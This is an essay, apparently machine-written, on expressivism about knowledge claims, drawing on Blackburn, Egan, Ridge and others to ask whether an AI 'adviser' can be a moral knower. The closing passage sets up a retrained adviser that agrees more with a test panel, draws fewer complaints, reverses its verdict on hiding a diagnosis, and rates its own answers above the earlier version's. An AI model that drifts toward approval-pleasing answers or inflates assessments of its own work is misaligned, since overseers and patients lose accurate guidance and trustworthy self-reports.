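# Expressivism about knowledge claims and whether an AI can be called a moral knower

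## What it means to call something a moral knower

To call someone a moral knower is to credit them with moral knowledge over a range of questions, such as when a lie is permissible or what doctors owe their patients. People might say this of a wise friend, a good judge, or an AI system that answers moral questions. Whether they would be right about the AI system depends partly on what a speaker does with the word "knows". On the usual view, the speaker reports a fact about the knower. Expressivists about knowledge think that the speaker also, or instead, expresses an attitude, something like a readiness to trust the knower's judgment. If they are right, "this system is a moral knower" is at least partly an endorsement, and evidence about the system would not be enough to settle it.

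Expressivism began as a view about ethics, and it is easier to grasp there.

### From "lying is wrong" to moral knowledge

Expressivists hold that someone who says "Lying is wrong" voices, rather than reports, a practical attitude against lying, such as disapproval, and that the sentence gets its meaning from that attitude. In their view, the sentence does not describe lying, even though it has the same grammar as "Lying is common", which does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* uses booing to illustrate the difference between voicing an attitude and reporting it. A person can show dislike of something by saying "I dislike it", which is a statement about the speaker, or by booing, which is not a statement. Expressivists place "Lying is wrong" nearer to the boo. They do not think it means "I disapprove of lying". If it did, a person who condemned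 lying and a person who defended it would each be describing themselves, and both could be right.

Chrisman (2009), in *Expressivism, Truth, and (Self-) Knowledge*, names two attractions of expressivism. It lets people go on making moral judgments without supposing that the world contains moral facts, whose standing many philosophers doubt. It also explains why people who sincerely judge an act wrong tend to feel some pull against doing it, because on this view the judgment is itself a motivating attitude. A philosopher who treats the judgment as an ordinary belief has to add a link between that belief and the motive.

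Early expressivists, including A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson, faced a logical problem. In 1965 Peter Geach pointed out that people can use moral sentences without voicing the attitudes those sentences are supposed to express. Someone who says "If lying is wrong, then so is lying to your mother" has not condemned anything. As Simon Blackburn put it to Dall'Agnol (2002), in *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*, nobody can put a "hurray" after an "if". In 1977 J. L. Mackie agreed with the expressivists that there are no moral facts, and concluded that ordinary moral talk is full of mistakes because it presupposes such facts. Blackburn did not accept that Geach had refuted expressivism or that ordinary speakers were making the mistakes Mackie described. In a project he named quasi-realism, he tried to show, starting from attitudes alone, that people may still talk about morality as realists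 do.

A quasi-realist hopes to justify using many kinds of moral sentence besides conditionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism* lists several, including "Fred believes that stealing is wrong" and "Stealing would remain wrong regardless of what anyone thought of it". Blackburn distinguishes a slow track, on which the quasi-realist explains each kind of sentence in turn, from a fast track, on which the quasi-realist first justifies calling moral sentences "true" and expects this to justify the other realist phrases as well.

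The fast track relies on minimalism about truth, the theory that the schema "the proposition that p is true if and only if p" gives the whole meaning of "true". Calling "lying is wrong" true is then just saying that lying is wrong. The word is still useful because it lets a speaker endorse a whole set of statements without repeating them, as in the example "Everything the president said was true" from *Minimalism and Expressivism* (McDonald 2012). If minimalists are right, an expressivist who condemns lying can add "and that is true" without committing to anything more.

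Chrisman thinks a problem arises once "true" means so little, because "fact" and "belief" then seem to mean little too: a fact is only a true proposition, and to believe that lying is wrong is only to accept that it is. Expressivists and realists then assert all the same sentences, and it becomes hard to say what they disagree about. Blackburn replies, in the interview with Dall'Agnol, that expressivists can accept a thin notion of truth but need a solid notion of representation. On his view, "There is a table in this room" represents how the room is, while moral talk has a different function, closer to that of an intention or a plan. Philosophers still dispute whether this distinction can be maintained. Expressivists about knowledge need it too, since they think that "she knows" differs in kind from "she is tall".

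Even if the quasi-realist can account for moral truth this easily, a true moral belief is not enough for moral knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes a man who flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, so his belief was true, but he did not know it would. Someone could likewise come to believe, for no reason, that lying is wrong. A quasi-realist who agrees that lying is wrong still has to explain what separates this lucky person from someone who knows it.

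Ayer avoided the problem by denying that there is any ethical knowledge. Chrisman calls that drastic, because people claim and ascribe such knowledge all the time. If Suzy sincerely and correctly says that torture is wrong, and has a right to say so, it seems correct to say that she knows it. Quasi-realists can hardly dismiss this, because they have promised to make sense of ordinary moral talk. Valencia Pacheco (2023), in *Expressivism and Moral Epistemology*, argues that the promise covers talk of knowledge as much as talk of truth, and finds that expressivists have so far done little to explain talk of knowledge.

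Expressivists have trouble keeping the idea of moral knowledge because beliefs are open to epistemic assessment and desires are not, a problem Bob Beddor raised in *Noncognitivism and Epistemic Evaluations* (2019). A belief about the weather can rest on good evidence and amount to knowledge. A desire for tea can be sensible or foolish, but it would be a confusion to call it knowledge. If moral judgments resemble desires, as expressivists say, it is hard to see how any of them could be knowledge. Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, the other leading quasi-realist, respond by reexamining the word "knows".

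### What a speaker does with "knows"

Most epistemologists take "knows" to be factive, which means that nobody can know what is false. For example, nobody knows that 84 is prime, because it isn't. But when a team comes from far behind to win at the last second, people may say that the spectators "knew" it would lose. Allan Hazlett has argued from such remarks that the verb is not factive, though most other epistemologists interpret them as exaggeration.

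"Knows" is factive, so anyone who says "Maria knows that lying is wrong" is committed to the claim that lying is wrong. For an expressivist about ethics, that speaker has taken a stand against lying, whatever else they have said about Maria. A speaker who attributes moral knowledge can therefore be endorsing the verdict even if "knows" is otherwise purely descriptive. Whether the speaker also endorses Maria as a judge is more contested.

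Descriptivists hold that "S knows that p" reports a fact about S. In the textbook version, S knows that p if p is true, S believes p, and S has justification for believing it. These conditions are not enough. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined thirsty travelers who see a mirage, walk toward it and happen to find water under a rock there. Their belief that there was water was apparently well supported, but it was true only by luck. Philosophers have proposed many further conditions to rule out luck, and none of the resulting analyses has been widely accepted. Descriptivists may disagree about what the missing condition is and still hold that whether S meets it is a matter of fact.

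Epistemic expressivists ask what people are doing when they judge that somebody knows something. Carter and Chrisman (2011), in *Is Epistemic Expressivism Incompatible with Inquiry?*, trace this approach to ethics, where expressivists ask what people are doing when they judge something good instead of asking what goodness is. According to Duval and Côté-Bouchard (2023), in *The Motivation Problem of Epistemic Expressivists*, expressivists agree that knowledge claims express conative states, which, like desires and intentions, aim to change the world rather than represent it. Some versions add an ordinary belief about the knower. The accounts differ over which attitude is expressed. For Blackburn it is confidence that no improvement would overturn the verdict, and for Gibbard it is a plan to rely on the person's judgment.

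The change of question helps with Beddor's puzzle because, if "Suzy knows" expresses an attitude toward Suzy's judgment, that judgment can be either a belief about cows on a hill or a desire-like stance on torture. Chrisman grants, for the sake of argument, that an ethical expressivist can answer the puzzle this way without contradicting the rest of the theory. He does not claim that the resulting account of knowledge is correct.

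The attitude that a knowledge claim expresses belongs to the speaker. Jonathan Kvanvig objected that a being like Spock, highly intelligent but without feelings, could surely know things. Carter and Chrisman reply that expressivists can agree, because their theory concerns the state of mind of whoever attributes the knowledge. Likewise, an expressivist can call a computer system a knower without supposing that it has feelings or plans, although it may still need something like beliefs. Epistemic expressivists also do not tell anyone to stop attributing knowledge. On a minimalist view of truth, "the system knows" can be true, and calling it true simply repeats the attribution.

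### Three attributions

Three claims about a system are easy to confuse: that it knows that p, that it knows whether p, and that it is a moral knower.

Saying "It knows that p" commits the speaker to p, whereas saying "It knows whether p" commits the speaker only to the claim that it has the right answer, whichever that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sooyung can know whether a shop is open by knowing that it is not open. Someone with no idea about the shop's hours can therefore say that Sooyung knows whether it is open, and go and ask her. People who consult an adviser are usually in this position, because they would have less need to ask if they had already settled the question.

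"It is a moral knower" is a claim about a range of questions, so one correct verdict is not enough to support it. A child may know that it is wrong to hurt the cat and still not be someone we would consult about medical ethics. The claim also allows for error on some of those questions. When a moral knower gets a case wrong, "it knows that p" is false for that case.

The word "knows" may have a weaker and a stronger sense. A teacher who is asked how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria might just count the correct answers, without caring how each student arrived at theirs. Some epistemologists conclude that there is a lightweight kind of knowledge that requires only true belief. Two people could then seem to disagree about whether a system knows something when one of them means only that it got the answer right. In what follows, both speakers use "knows" in the stronger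 sense, in which a lucky guess does not count.

### Ana, Ben and the adviser

In this invented example, an AI system called the adviser answers moral questions. A user asks whether a doctor may hide a diagnosis from a patient because the patient's family wants it hidden. The patient is competent, meaning able to understand the diagnosis and make decisions about it. The adviser answers that the doctor may not. Testers had earlier given the adviser 100 cases that a panel had discussed and decided, and it gave the panel's verdict in 90 of them.

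Ana and Ben have both read the test results. They agree on the numbers and every other fact of this sort, and both think the doctor must not hide the diagnosis. Ana says the adviser knows this, but Ben says it does not.

Because they share the verdict, factivity cannot explain the dispute. If Ben had thought that the doctor may keep quiet, he would have had to deny that the adviser knows otherwise, and the argument would have been about medical ethics. The 90 percent figure measures agreement with the panel, and it measures correctness only for someone who also judges that the panel was right. In some of the ten cases where the two disagreed, the adviser may have been right and the panel wrong.

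A descriptivist will suspect that Ana or Ben has missed something. Perhaps the adviser has no beliefs, in which case most epistemologists would say it has no knowledge. Or perhaps it reached this answer by luck, like the travelers who found water. The test results don't rule out either possibility, so the facts Ana and Ben agree on may be incomplete.

Some descriptivists, the contextualists, instead think that "knows" means something like "meets the standard in force here", and that the standard shifts with the speaker's situation. Ana would then be saying that the adviser meets her standard and Ben that it fails his stricter one, so both could be right. *Not Expressivist Enough*, a paper about disagreements of this form, replies that the argument sometimes continues after both sides have spelled out their standards. Ana and Ben can agree that the adviser meets her standard and fails his,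 and still differ over whether it knows. For an expressivist, the remaining disagreement is a clash of attitudes. The paper compares this to two people who agree that football is dangerous but clash because one wants to play and the other doesn't want them to.

The evidence here is only a judgment about how such conversations go, and people also argue stubbornly over plain matters of fact. A descriptivist can say that Ana and Ben face a hard factual question that neither can yet answer. There may not even be a neutral list of facts for them to agree on, since *Not Expressivist Enough* also argues that speakers with all the same evidence can disagree about whether someone believes something. If so, "the adviser believes it" may be no more a plain report than "the adviser knows it".

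Finding a further fact might not settle the matter either. In *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology*, Clarke-Doane argues that settling the facts, even those about knowledge and justification, leaves questions of intellectual policy open. Ben could concede that the adviser meets the correct definition of knowledge, whatever it is, and still wonder whether to let it decide what he tells a patient. When Ana says that the adviser knows, she seems to have also answered that question. It remains unclear whether one of them has missed a further fact about the adviser or they differ only in what they endorse.

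## Blackburn: knowledge as confidence that no improvement would overturn a verdict

Blackburn thinks there is plenty of moral knowledge, although he admits that his view can seem to leave no room for it. In his interview with Dall'Agnol, he attributes this impression to a picture of knowledge in which people receive information from outside and form a representation of how things are. A moral judgment that expresses an attitude does not fit this picture. Blackburn suggests looking instead at what people do when they claim knowledge or credit others with it.

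Blackburn holds that people should not be unkind to children and, quite firmly, that there ought to be a minimum wage, but he would claim to know only the first. He does not know much economics, and an economist might change his mind by persuading him that a minimum wage keeps work from getting done. He cannot imagine an argument that would change his mind about unkindness to children. He says on page 105 of the interview that one function of claiming knowledge is "to signal whether you are open or not to the defeasibility", meaning the possibility that something will overturn the opinion.

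An improvement in the person who holds a moral opinion might overturn it. Valencia Pacheco draws this part of the account from Blackburn's essay "Securing the Nots" (1996) and from page 318 of his book *Ruling Passions* (1998). A judge can become better informed, more imaginative, more coherent, or more sensitive to fine distinctions. Someone who thinks racial discrimination is permissible relies on an arbitrary distinction, and would have to give up the opinion if they gave up the distinction. A correct moral judgment is stable, meaning that it would survive every such improvement. Valencia Pacheco uses stability as a stand-in for truth, but doubts that Blackburn would accept it as a complete theory of truth. Combined with the interview, this gives an account on which someone who says "I know" expresses confidence that no improvement would overturn the verdict.

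Someone who says "I feel completely sure" can add "but I don't know" without contradiction. By adding this, the speaker leaves open a question that saying "I know" would close.

### Starting from what the claim does

According to Hossein Khani's *Blackburn's Wittgenstein*, Blackburn begins with what a kind of talk does in people's lives, without assuming that it describes anything, and only afterwards allows that its sentences can be true, in the minimal sense of "true". He does not offer a definition of knowledge, which would state the conditions under which "Maria knows that lying is wrong" is true.

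Hossein Khani explains that Blackburn treats talk about meaning in the same way. Blackburn accepts that "Jones uses the word 'plus' for addition" is true just when Jones does use it that way, and he does not look for a mental image or a stored instruction in Jones that makes it true. He can likewise accept that "Maria knows that lying is wrong" is true if and only if Maria knows that lying is wrong. We cannot use this condition to tell a knower from a lucky guesser. Blackburn declines only to give a more informative condition, of the kind that epistemologists have sought since the mirage cases.

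This means Blackburn can skip their search, but his account must still fit how people use the word "knows". Hossein Khani quotes Blackburn's 1986 remark that the contrast with realism "comes not in the things you end up saying" but in the theory that entitles people to say them. Blackburn has promised to leave ordinary talk as it is, so if his account implied that people should credit knowledge where they plainly refuse to, he could not dismiss their refusal as a confusion.

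### Betting on an atom

Blackburn compares moral knowledge with knowledge of probabilities. He takes from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey the idea that people who call something probable are expressing a degree of confidence. This raises the same puzzle as in ethics. A physicist can know the half-life of a radioactive atom, but it is hard to see how if statements of probability only express confidence.

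The puzzle is sharpest when the statement concerns a single case. Suppose someone says that this atom has a one-half chance of decaying within the hour. The statement is compatible with either outcome. Some philosophers say that a tendency in the atom makes it true. A follower of Ramsey asks what a person with that opinion does. Among other things, they would pay up to 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the atom decays, and they correct their odds as results come in.

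Invented figures show how the correcting works. Two bettors have different opening guesses about atoms of this type. One puts the chance of decay within the hour at 20 percent and the other at 80, and each gives the guess as much weight as ten observations. A standard rule for revising such estimates is

new estimate = (10 × opening guess + decays seen) ÷ (10 + atoms watched).

They watch 1,000 atoms for an hour, and 500 decay. The first bettor's estimate is now 49.7 percent and the second's is 50.3. At the start, ten decays in a row would have moved the first bettor's estimate from 20 percent to 60. Now the same run would move it only to 50.2. Both can reasonably expect that further watching won't change their odds much, and neither has had to say what makes a statement about one atom true.

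Blackburn tells Dall'Agnol that people start with a guess and reach "more and more solidly based opinions" until they "give up on the chance of improvement". He thinks they begin to talk of knowledge at about that point.

The betting comparison fits ethics less well. Atoms decay at the same rate whatever bettors think, and a bettor with bad odds loses money. A person with a bad moral opinion may lose nothing, and anyone trying to correct it has to use other moral opinions. Blackburn accepts this. In Hossein Khani's account, Blackburn holds that nobody can reach a verdict without using the parts of the mind that reach verdicts. He advises undecided people to keep gathering evidence and trying to better understand the situation until one option outweighs the other, in the hope that enough effort can settle any question.

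There is more reason to hope that no improvement would overturn a verdict about atoms than one about morals. Blackburn contrasts morals with mathematics, where disputes are rare, and few people would dispute the examples of moral knowledge he gives in the interview. He says that pleasure is better than pain, and that it is better to be rewarded for what one deserves than for what one doesn't, and calls these "little bits of moral knowledge". Someone who calls a judge a moral knower across medical ethics is claiming much more than this.

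### Crediting someone else

When someone says "I know", they express confidence in a verdict they themselves hold. Blackburn says he would insist that others take his word about kindness to children. He does not ask whether he came by the opinion in a respectable way, and people who say "I know" usually don't ask this either.

The question does come up when the knower is someone else. If Ana says "Maria knows that lying is wrong", she shares Maria's verdict and takes it to be secure. But Ana could think the verdict secure and still wonder whether Maria knows it, since Maria may have picked it up from a horoscope. Kappel (2010), in *Expressivism about Knowledge and the Value of Knowledge*, allows for this by having the speaker approve of both the belief and the "epistemic position" from which the person holds it. Blackburn's examples are about himself, so they mainly show approval of the belief.

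### A coin that lands on "slavery is wrong"

Suppose someone writes "slavery is wrong" on one side of a coin and "slavery is permissible" on the other, tosses it, and gets "slavery is wrong". No gain in information, imagination or coherence would overturn that verdict. If "knows" expressed only confidence in the verdict, anyone confident that slavery is wrong should be willing to say that the coin knows it.

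A defender could answer that coins have no opinions, but a person can form one by flipping a coin. Suppose Carl, who has never thought about slavery, does this and comes to believe that slavery is wrong. He still doesn't know that it is wrong, even though his opinion is correct and as secure as a moral opinion can be, in the sense that nobody who improved as a judge would give it up.

The problem extends beyond coins. If stability stands in for truth, then being sure that a verdict is stable is much the same as being sure that it is true. "Carl knows" would then mean little more than "Carl is right, and I am sure of it", and it would apply to every lucky opinion that the speaker confidently shares. Blackburn also couldn't say "I know that slavery is wrong and Carl doesn't", since he and Carl hold the same verdict, yet people say such things without difficulty.

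"Knows whether" causes further trouble, because a speaker can say that Sooyung knows whether the shop is open without having reached a verdict themselves. Any confidence the speaker expresses must then be about Sooyung or how she found out.

Perhaps, then, the confidence is in the judge. This suits the phrase "moral knower", which credits someone with knowledge across a range of questions, but it fits single verdicts badly. An exhausted doctor with excellent judgment might settle a hard case by tossing a coin and get it right by luck. People who trust the doctor's judgment in general would not say that the doctor knew the answer. And the child who knows that it is wrong to hurt the cat may be a poor judge of most other things.

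Blackburn would have his own reason to be wary of relying entirely on the judge. He complains to Dall'Agnol about the philosopher John McDowell and some of his followers, who hold that moral truths strike properly trained people in the right way. On their view, he says, everyone else "could basically go hang", and he calls the position elitist. Trusting a judge without asking how the judge reaches a verdict seems open to the same complaint.

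Blackburn's remarks on probability help with the remaining question of how the verdict was reached. In discussing the minimum wage, he asks whether something could overturn an opinion, whereas in discussing probability he talks about giving up on the chance of improving it. The difference matters for Carl, who started with a guess and never got past it. Nothing is going to overturn his verdict, but the way he reached it could be much improved. On this reading, someone who says "S knows that p" expresses confidence that p is secure and that S's way of reaching it would also stand up to improvement, so that a better judge would still regard it as a good way to decide the question. It need not be the best possible way. The child's reasons about the cat are good enough, though they could be fuller.

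This extends what Blackburn only hints at in the interview, but it fits his interest in how people come by their opinions. Reliability is an obvious standard for a way of reaching verdicts, and he gave a lecture called "Knowledge, Truth, and Reliability" (British Academy, 1985, *Proceedings* for 1984, pp. 167–187).

### What reliability adds

The simplest measure of reliability is how often a method gets the right answer. Carl's coin had an even chance of telling him that slavery is permissible, so it does badly. Valencia Pacheco argues that expressivists can make sense of reliability in ethics as a non-accidental connection with truth. If stability takes the place of truth, a reliable method leads to stable judgments by more than luck. Speakers who call a method reliable in this sense must use their own moral opinions to decide which judgments are stable. Anyone who treats the adviser's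 90 percent agreement with the panel as a score for correctness relies on their own moral opinions in the same way.

Counting right answers is not enough, though. If Carl tosses a coin with "slavery is wrong" on both sides, it will never mislead him about slavery, but he still doesn't know that slavery is wrong. Kappel's very rough definition of a person's epistemic position toward p is the set of possible situations in which the person gets p right. By that measure, Carl's position is excellent. One could object that a method should also do well on other questions, and that a coin with "wrong" on both sides would condemn baking bread too. But it is hard to say how many other questions, or which ones, since the child does well on cats and perhaps on little else.

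Blackburn's work on meaning may offer something better. Saul Kripke imagined a skeptic who asks what distinguishes a person who adds and makes mistakes from someone correctly following another rule. As Hossein Khani reports, Blackburn answers that the skeptic has ignored the surrounding dispositions. People who add are disposed to give answers, and also to withdraw some of them and substitute others. The answers they would keep after investigation show which rule they are following.

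Blackburn was writing about addition and does not apply the point to Carl, but it applies quite naturally to him. Someone who knows that slavery is wrong would keep that verdict on hearing that slavery was profitable or customary. They would revise other verdicts on learning something relevant, for example that a supposed theft was a loan. The coin's verdict also stays the same, but only because no information could change it, so Carl has no way to correct himself as long as he follows the coin.

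These dispositions are facts about the judge, so an account that appeals to them is no longer only about the speaker's attitude. Michael Ridge, another expressivist, includes such a fact by adding that the speaker believes procedures of a kind the speaker endorses regulate the other person's judgment. Blackburn could make a similar addition, since he called signaling one's openness only "one of the functions" of claiming knowledge. He would still have to say who decides what counts as an improvement, and Andy Egan has objected that Blackburn's answer leaves speakers unable to suspect that their own stable judgments are wrong.

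### What Ana voices

When Ana says that the adviser knows the doctor must not hide the diagnosis, she condemns hiding it. She also treats the question as closed, as Blackburn treats the question about children. On the extended account, she is also confident that no improvement would discredit the way the adviser reached its answer.

Ben shares Ana's verdict, but he may hold it as Blackburn holds his opinion about the minimum wage. He believes it firmly but can imagine an experienced physician changing his mind, perhaps with evidence about how patients fare after hearing bad news. If so, he will not say that anyone knows it, including himself. His disagreement with Ana then has little to do with the adviser, since he would say the same about a human ethicist.

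If Ben also thinks the question is closed, his doubt must be about how the adviser got its answer. The test results are some evidence about this, but they don't settle it, because a system that had only learned to side against families could have matched the panel in most cases where a family wanted something hidden. Ana and Ben could check for such a habit by changing the case. They could tell the adviser that the patient herself, while competent, had asked the doctor to give the news to her family and not to her, which would lead a good judge to reconsider. They could then change only the patient's name, which should make no difference, or offer a bad argument for secrecy and see whether the adviser changes its answer.

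If the adviser changes its answer exactly when it should, Ben would have much less reason to compare it to a coin. He might still say that a few altered cases are not enough and ask for 50 more. Ana has seen the same results and thinks they are enough. When she says that the adviser knows, she expresses a confidence that Ben does not yet share.

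## What counts as an improvement, and by whose standards

On Blackburn's account, when Ana says that the adviser knows, she is confident that no improvement would discredit its verdict or the way it reached that verdict. How much she is claiming depends on what counts as an improvement. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge, 2015) quotes a passage from *Ruling Passions* in which Blackburn lists traits he admires in a judge, including information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He counts a change that gives a judge more of these as an improvement.

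In the case of the hidden diagnosis, a judge could gain information by learning how patients fare after hearing bad news. A more sensitive judge might notice that a patient who says "whatever you think best" is frightened. A more imaginative judge could better picture finding out, months later, what the whole family had known. A judge who lets doctors deceive patients but would be outraged to be deceived lacks coherence. Maturity is harder to define, though it presumably includes not being swayed too easily by the most recent sad story.

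Blackburn drew up the list to explain how he could doubt his own moral opinions. Expressivists need such an explanation because it isn't obvious how an attitude can be mistaken. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, compares believing that the cat is on the mat with wanting it to be there. If the cat is elsewhere, the belief is mistaken, but the desire is merely unsatisfied. An expressivist can correctly say that my judgment that stealing is wrong is mistaken if and only if stealing is not wrong, but this doesn't explain what attitude I express when I add "but I might be mistaken". Blackburn answers that I am worrying that I would change my mind if I became a better judge. He sees that other people have bad opinions because they lack some of the traits on his list, and thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself.

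### Repairs at sea

Calling imagination an improvement is itself a value judgment. Somebody could admire obedience in a judge instead, and no neutral test would show that Blackburn's list is the right one, nor does he look for one. He says that when he examines his opinions, he stands on one part of Neurath's boat and inspects the others. The philosopher Otto Neurath had compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must repair their ship at sea and can replace any plank as long as they are standing on others.

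Ana might suspect, for example, that she overrates imagination. She could check it against information by reading about cases in which vivid sympathy for one patient led doctors to neglect others. Later she might suspect that what she read was one-sided, and use her imagination to work out whose story was missing. She can question each of her standards in turn, but not all of them at once, because she would have no standard left to judge them by.

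Ridge notices that the list gives no guidance when the traits conflict. A doctor may become more sensitive to families' grief and, as a result, less consistent in treating patients. Ridge therefore replaces the list with the judge's standards as a whole, including any priorities among them.

Those standards can change as a person improves. Bex-Priestley imagines a hall of hypothetical judges, arranged by how informed and how sensitive they are. Bex-Priestley, who thinks the 2003 invasion of Iraq was wrong, stands somewhere in the hall and most admires a judge further along, called Irene. To doubt the opinion about Iraq is to allow that Irene might not share it. But Irene may admire someone else, whose opinion Bex-Priestley should then consider too. The chain might end with Edna, who sees nothing about herself to improve. If it instead goes on forever or circles back to Irene, the truth is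 whatever the judges eventually keep agreeing on.

A judgment is stable if it would survive every change its holder would regard as an improvement. Because people's standards change, Ridge asks when the holder must see the change as an improvement. Suppose a man joins a sect that teaches him to despise doubt. Joining was an improvement by the standards he ends up with but a disaster by those he started with. Ridge thinks a change counts if the holder approves of it at the time it happens. If a judgment survives every series of such changes, its holder has no rational way to abandon it. The man's path into the sect may qualify, if every step looked good to him when he took it, so a stable judgment need not be wise.

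### Egan's argument

The best-known objection to Blackburn's account of error is in Egan's *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007). Egan presents three claims that cannot all be true, although a quasi-realist seems to need the first two and to be unable to reject the third.

Egan takes the first claim from Blackburn's own remark about smugness. There is no kind of moral error that other people can make but that I can know in advance I am safe from. I may turn out to be better informed than my neighbor, but I would have to find that out.

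The second claim is that a person's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken. Philosophers often illustrate this with Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who aims only to make others suffer as much as possible. He has no muddled beliefs to sort out and would regard any softening as a decline, so his belief that torture is the thing to do is stable but false.

The third claim says that I, unlike Caligula, cannot be mistaken in this way. Egan derives it from Blackburn's account of error:

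- If my belief is mistaken, some improvement would lead me to give it up.
- If my belief is stable, no improvement would lead me to give it up.
- So no belief of mine is both stable and mistaken.

Egan calls an error of this kind fundamental. I can conclude that I am not making one without examining any of my beliefs, but I cannot conclude the same about Caligula. When I call his belief mistaken, I have in mind changes that I would consider improvements and he would resist. So I am guaranteed in advance against an error that he can make, which contradicts the first claim.

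The guarantee is that whichever of my beliefs are stable are true or, put differently, that I can correct any moral mistake I make by steps I would approve of. It doesn't identify which beliefs are stable, and most of them may not be. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, points out that since I can never be sure a particular belief is stable, I have some protection from smugness in practice, but he still finds the asymmetry worrying. Ridge adds that the asymmetry looks barely coherent, because every other quasi-realist can claim the same guarantee. If two quasi-realists had stable beliefs that contradicted each other, each could prove to their own satisfaction that the other was wrong. Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon have both endorsed versions of the objection.

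### Henry the dogmatist

In a reply published in 2009, Blackburn accused Egan of running together two principles, which he labeled (M) and (I). Both concern an opinion that is entrenched in my outlook:

- (M) If nothing I could *recognize* as an improvement would undermine the opinion, it is true.
- (I) If nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine the opinion, it is true.

Blackburn accepts (I) and rejects (M). Egan defined stability by what the believer would endorse as an improvement, but his derivation refers only to improving changes. Without that slip, it follows only that some real improvement would remove a mistaken belief, and the believer might not recognize that change as an improvement.

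Henry, an invented dogmatist, illustrates the difference. He believes that women should not vote, and regards any book or conversation that might shake this belief as a corrupting influence. Nothing he could recognize as an improvement would undermine the belief, but reading one of the books might. If Henry could rely on (M), he could conclude that his belief is true, but he cannot draw that conclusion from (I). (I) also allows for humility, since each of us can wonder whether we are like Henry on some subject without having noticed.

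Ridge agrees that Egan made this slip, but thinks the reply doesn't resolve the main difficulty. Quasi-realists aim to explain what state of mind people express when they say the things realists say, such as "My belief is stable, but it might be mistaken". According to Bex-Priestley, Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that Blackburn never says what state of mind this sentence expresses. To think my belief stable is to think that no change I consider an improvement would dislodge it. To think it might be mistaken is, on Blackburn's account, to approve of some change and think it might dislodge the belief. But the changes I approve of are the ones I consider improvements. I can say that Henry is wrong about which changes are improvements because I can compare his standards with mine, but I have no second set of standards to compare with my own.

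*Fallibility for Expressivists*, by Beddor, raises a different complaint. Beddor imagines a student, Ava, who argues in a term paper that eating meat is wrong. Ava thinks that even someone fully informed, sensitive and imaginative might not know all the moral truths, so her belief might be mistaken even if it survived every improvement. Blackburn replies to this sort of worry that if a belief is false, "an improvement is clearly on the cards, namely, replacing it with the truth". That secures (I), but only by counting the correction of moral errors as an improvement. Ava's fear that she is mistaken then becomes a fear that her belief would not survive changes that include correcting her mistakes, which does not explain what it is to fear being mistaken.

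### What would happen and what might

Ridge tries to supply the missing state of mind by distinguishing what would happen from what might happen. Ridge is extremely confident that a dropped pen would fall, but also allows that a pen might be dropped and not fall, because a fairy might hold it up. These thoughts are consistent because the first concerns situations much like the actual one, while the second covers every situation that Ridge has not ruled out with certainty, however remote.

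Moral doubt can work in the same way. Ridge believes that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, and expects that no further evidence or reflection would change this belief. Ridge thinks that even a moral saint would not disagree, but is not quite certain of that, and may lack the imagination to think of an argument that would overturn the belief. So a person can consistently judge that a belief would survive every improvement and also that it might not.

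The contradiction returns for someone who is certain that no possible improvement could dislodge a belief, a condition Ridge calls hyper-stability. Ridge blames the certainty, which is smug whether or not the person is an expressivist. Nobody should be that sure of a substantive moral claim, because nobody can completely rule out nihilism, the view that nothing is really good.

Bex-Priestley accepts that the two thoughts about the pen are consistent but thinks that Egan needs a different one. I can say that the pen would fall and that it might not, but not that it might both fall and not fall. Likewise, even if I am certain of nothing, one of my judgments may be stable without my knowing it. On Blackburn's account of error, to suppose that this judgment is false is to suppose that a change I approve of would dislodge a judgment that no change I approve of would dislodge. An expressivist who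 sees this has to accept that, necessarily, if my judgment is stable, then it is true, which is very close to the principle (M) that Blackburn rejected.

I think Bex-Priestley is right about this, as long as doubt about a moral belief is doubt about whether it would survive improvement. Ridge has shown how I can doubt any particular belief, including one I think is stable. But Ridge has not shown how I can suppose that a belief is both stable and false, as realists easily can.

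Bex-Priestley concludes that quasi-realism, as Blackburn first described it, fails at this point, and recommends accepting the result. Expressivists can still doubt every one of their judgments. They only have to give up the thought that their false judgments are beyond correction, and Bex-Priestley doubts that ordinary people, who "do not think about the a priori", would miss it. Expressivists also need not feel superior to other people, since they can learn by meeting them that most are just as able to correct their mistakes. Bex-Priestley thinks realists have more to worry about, because they must explain why they, and not Caligula, have access to the moral facts.

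Lenman also describes smugness as a vice of moral conversation, whose opposite is a catastrophic lack of confidence in one's own convictions. Quasi-realists can aim for the mean between the two and expect the same humility from others as from themselves. This deals with smug behavior, but it does not remove Egan's asymmetry.

Accepting the guarantee raises another problem for expressivists, who usually say that their theory leaves open what makes acts wrong. A necessary link between stability and truth seems to answer that question by implying that an act is wrong because an ideal judge would condemn it. Bex-Priestley denies this, claiming only that the best judges believe truths, not that their beliefs make them true. The link still rules out the possibility, which some moral philosophers take seriously, that careful reflection could leave a person permanently wrong.

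Beddor avoids the guarantee by rejecting Blackburn's account of doubt. On Beddor's account, when Ava says "I might be mistaken", she expresses some confidence that eating meat is not wrong. She can therefore be uncertain even while supposing that her belief would survive every improvement. But if moral judgments are attitudes, Beddor has to explain what a degree of moral confidence is. A person can be fairly sure that something is very wrong, or very sure that it is slightly wrong, and a single scale of disapproval cannot capture both confidence and severity. Beddor proposes that being more certain means planning more firmly to blame, while thinking an act worse means planning to blame it more severely. If this works, expressivists can admit that fundamental error is possible, but they can no longer use stability in place of truth in an account of knowledge.

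### Judging a retrained adviser

Suppose the developer retrains the adviser. The new version agrees with the panel in 97 of the 100 cases, up from 90, and users complain about it less. Its advice is now that the doctor may hide the diagnosis if the family asks. When testers show it both versions' answers without labels, it rates its own higher.

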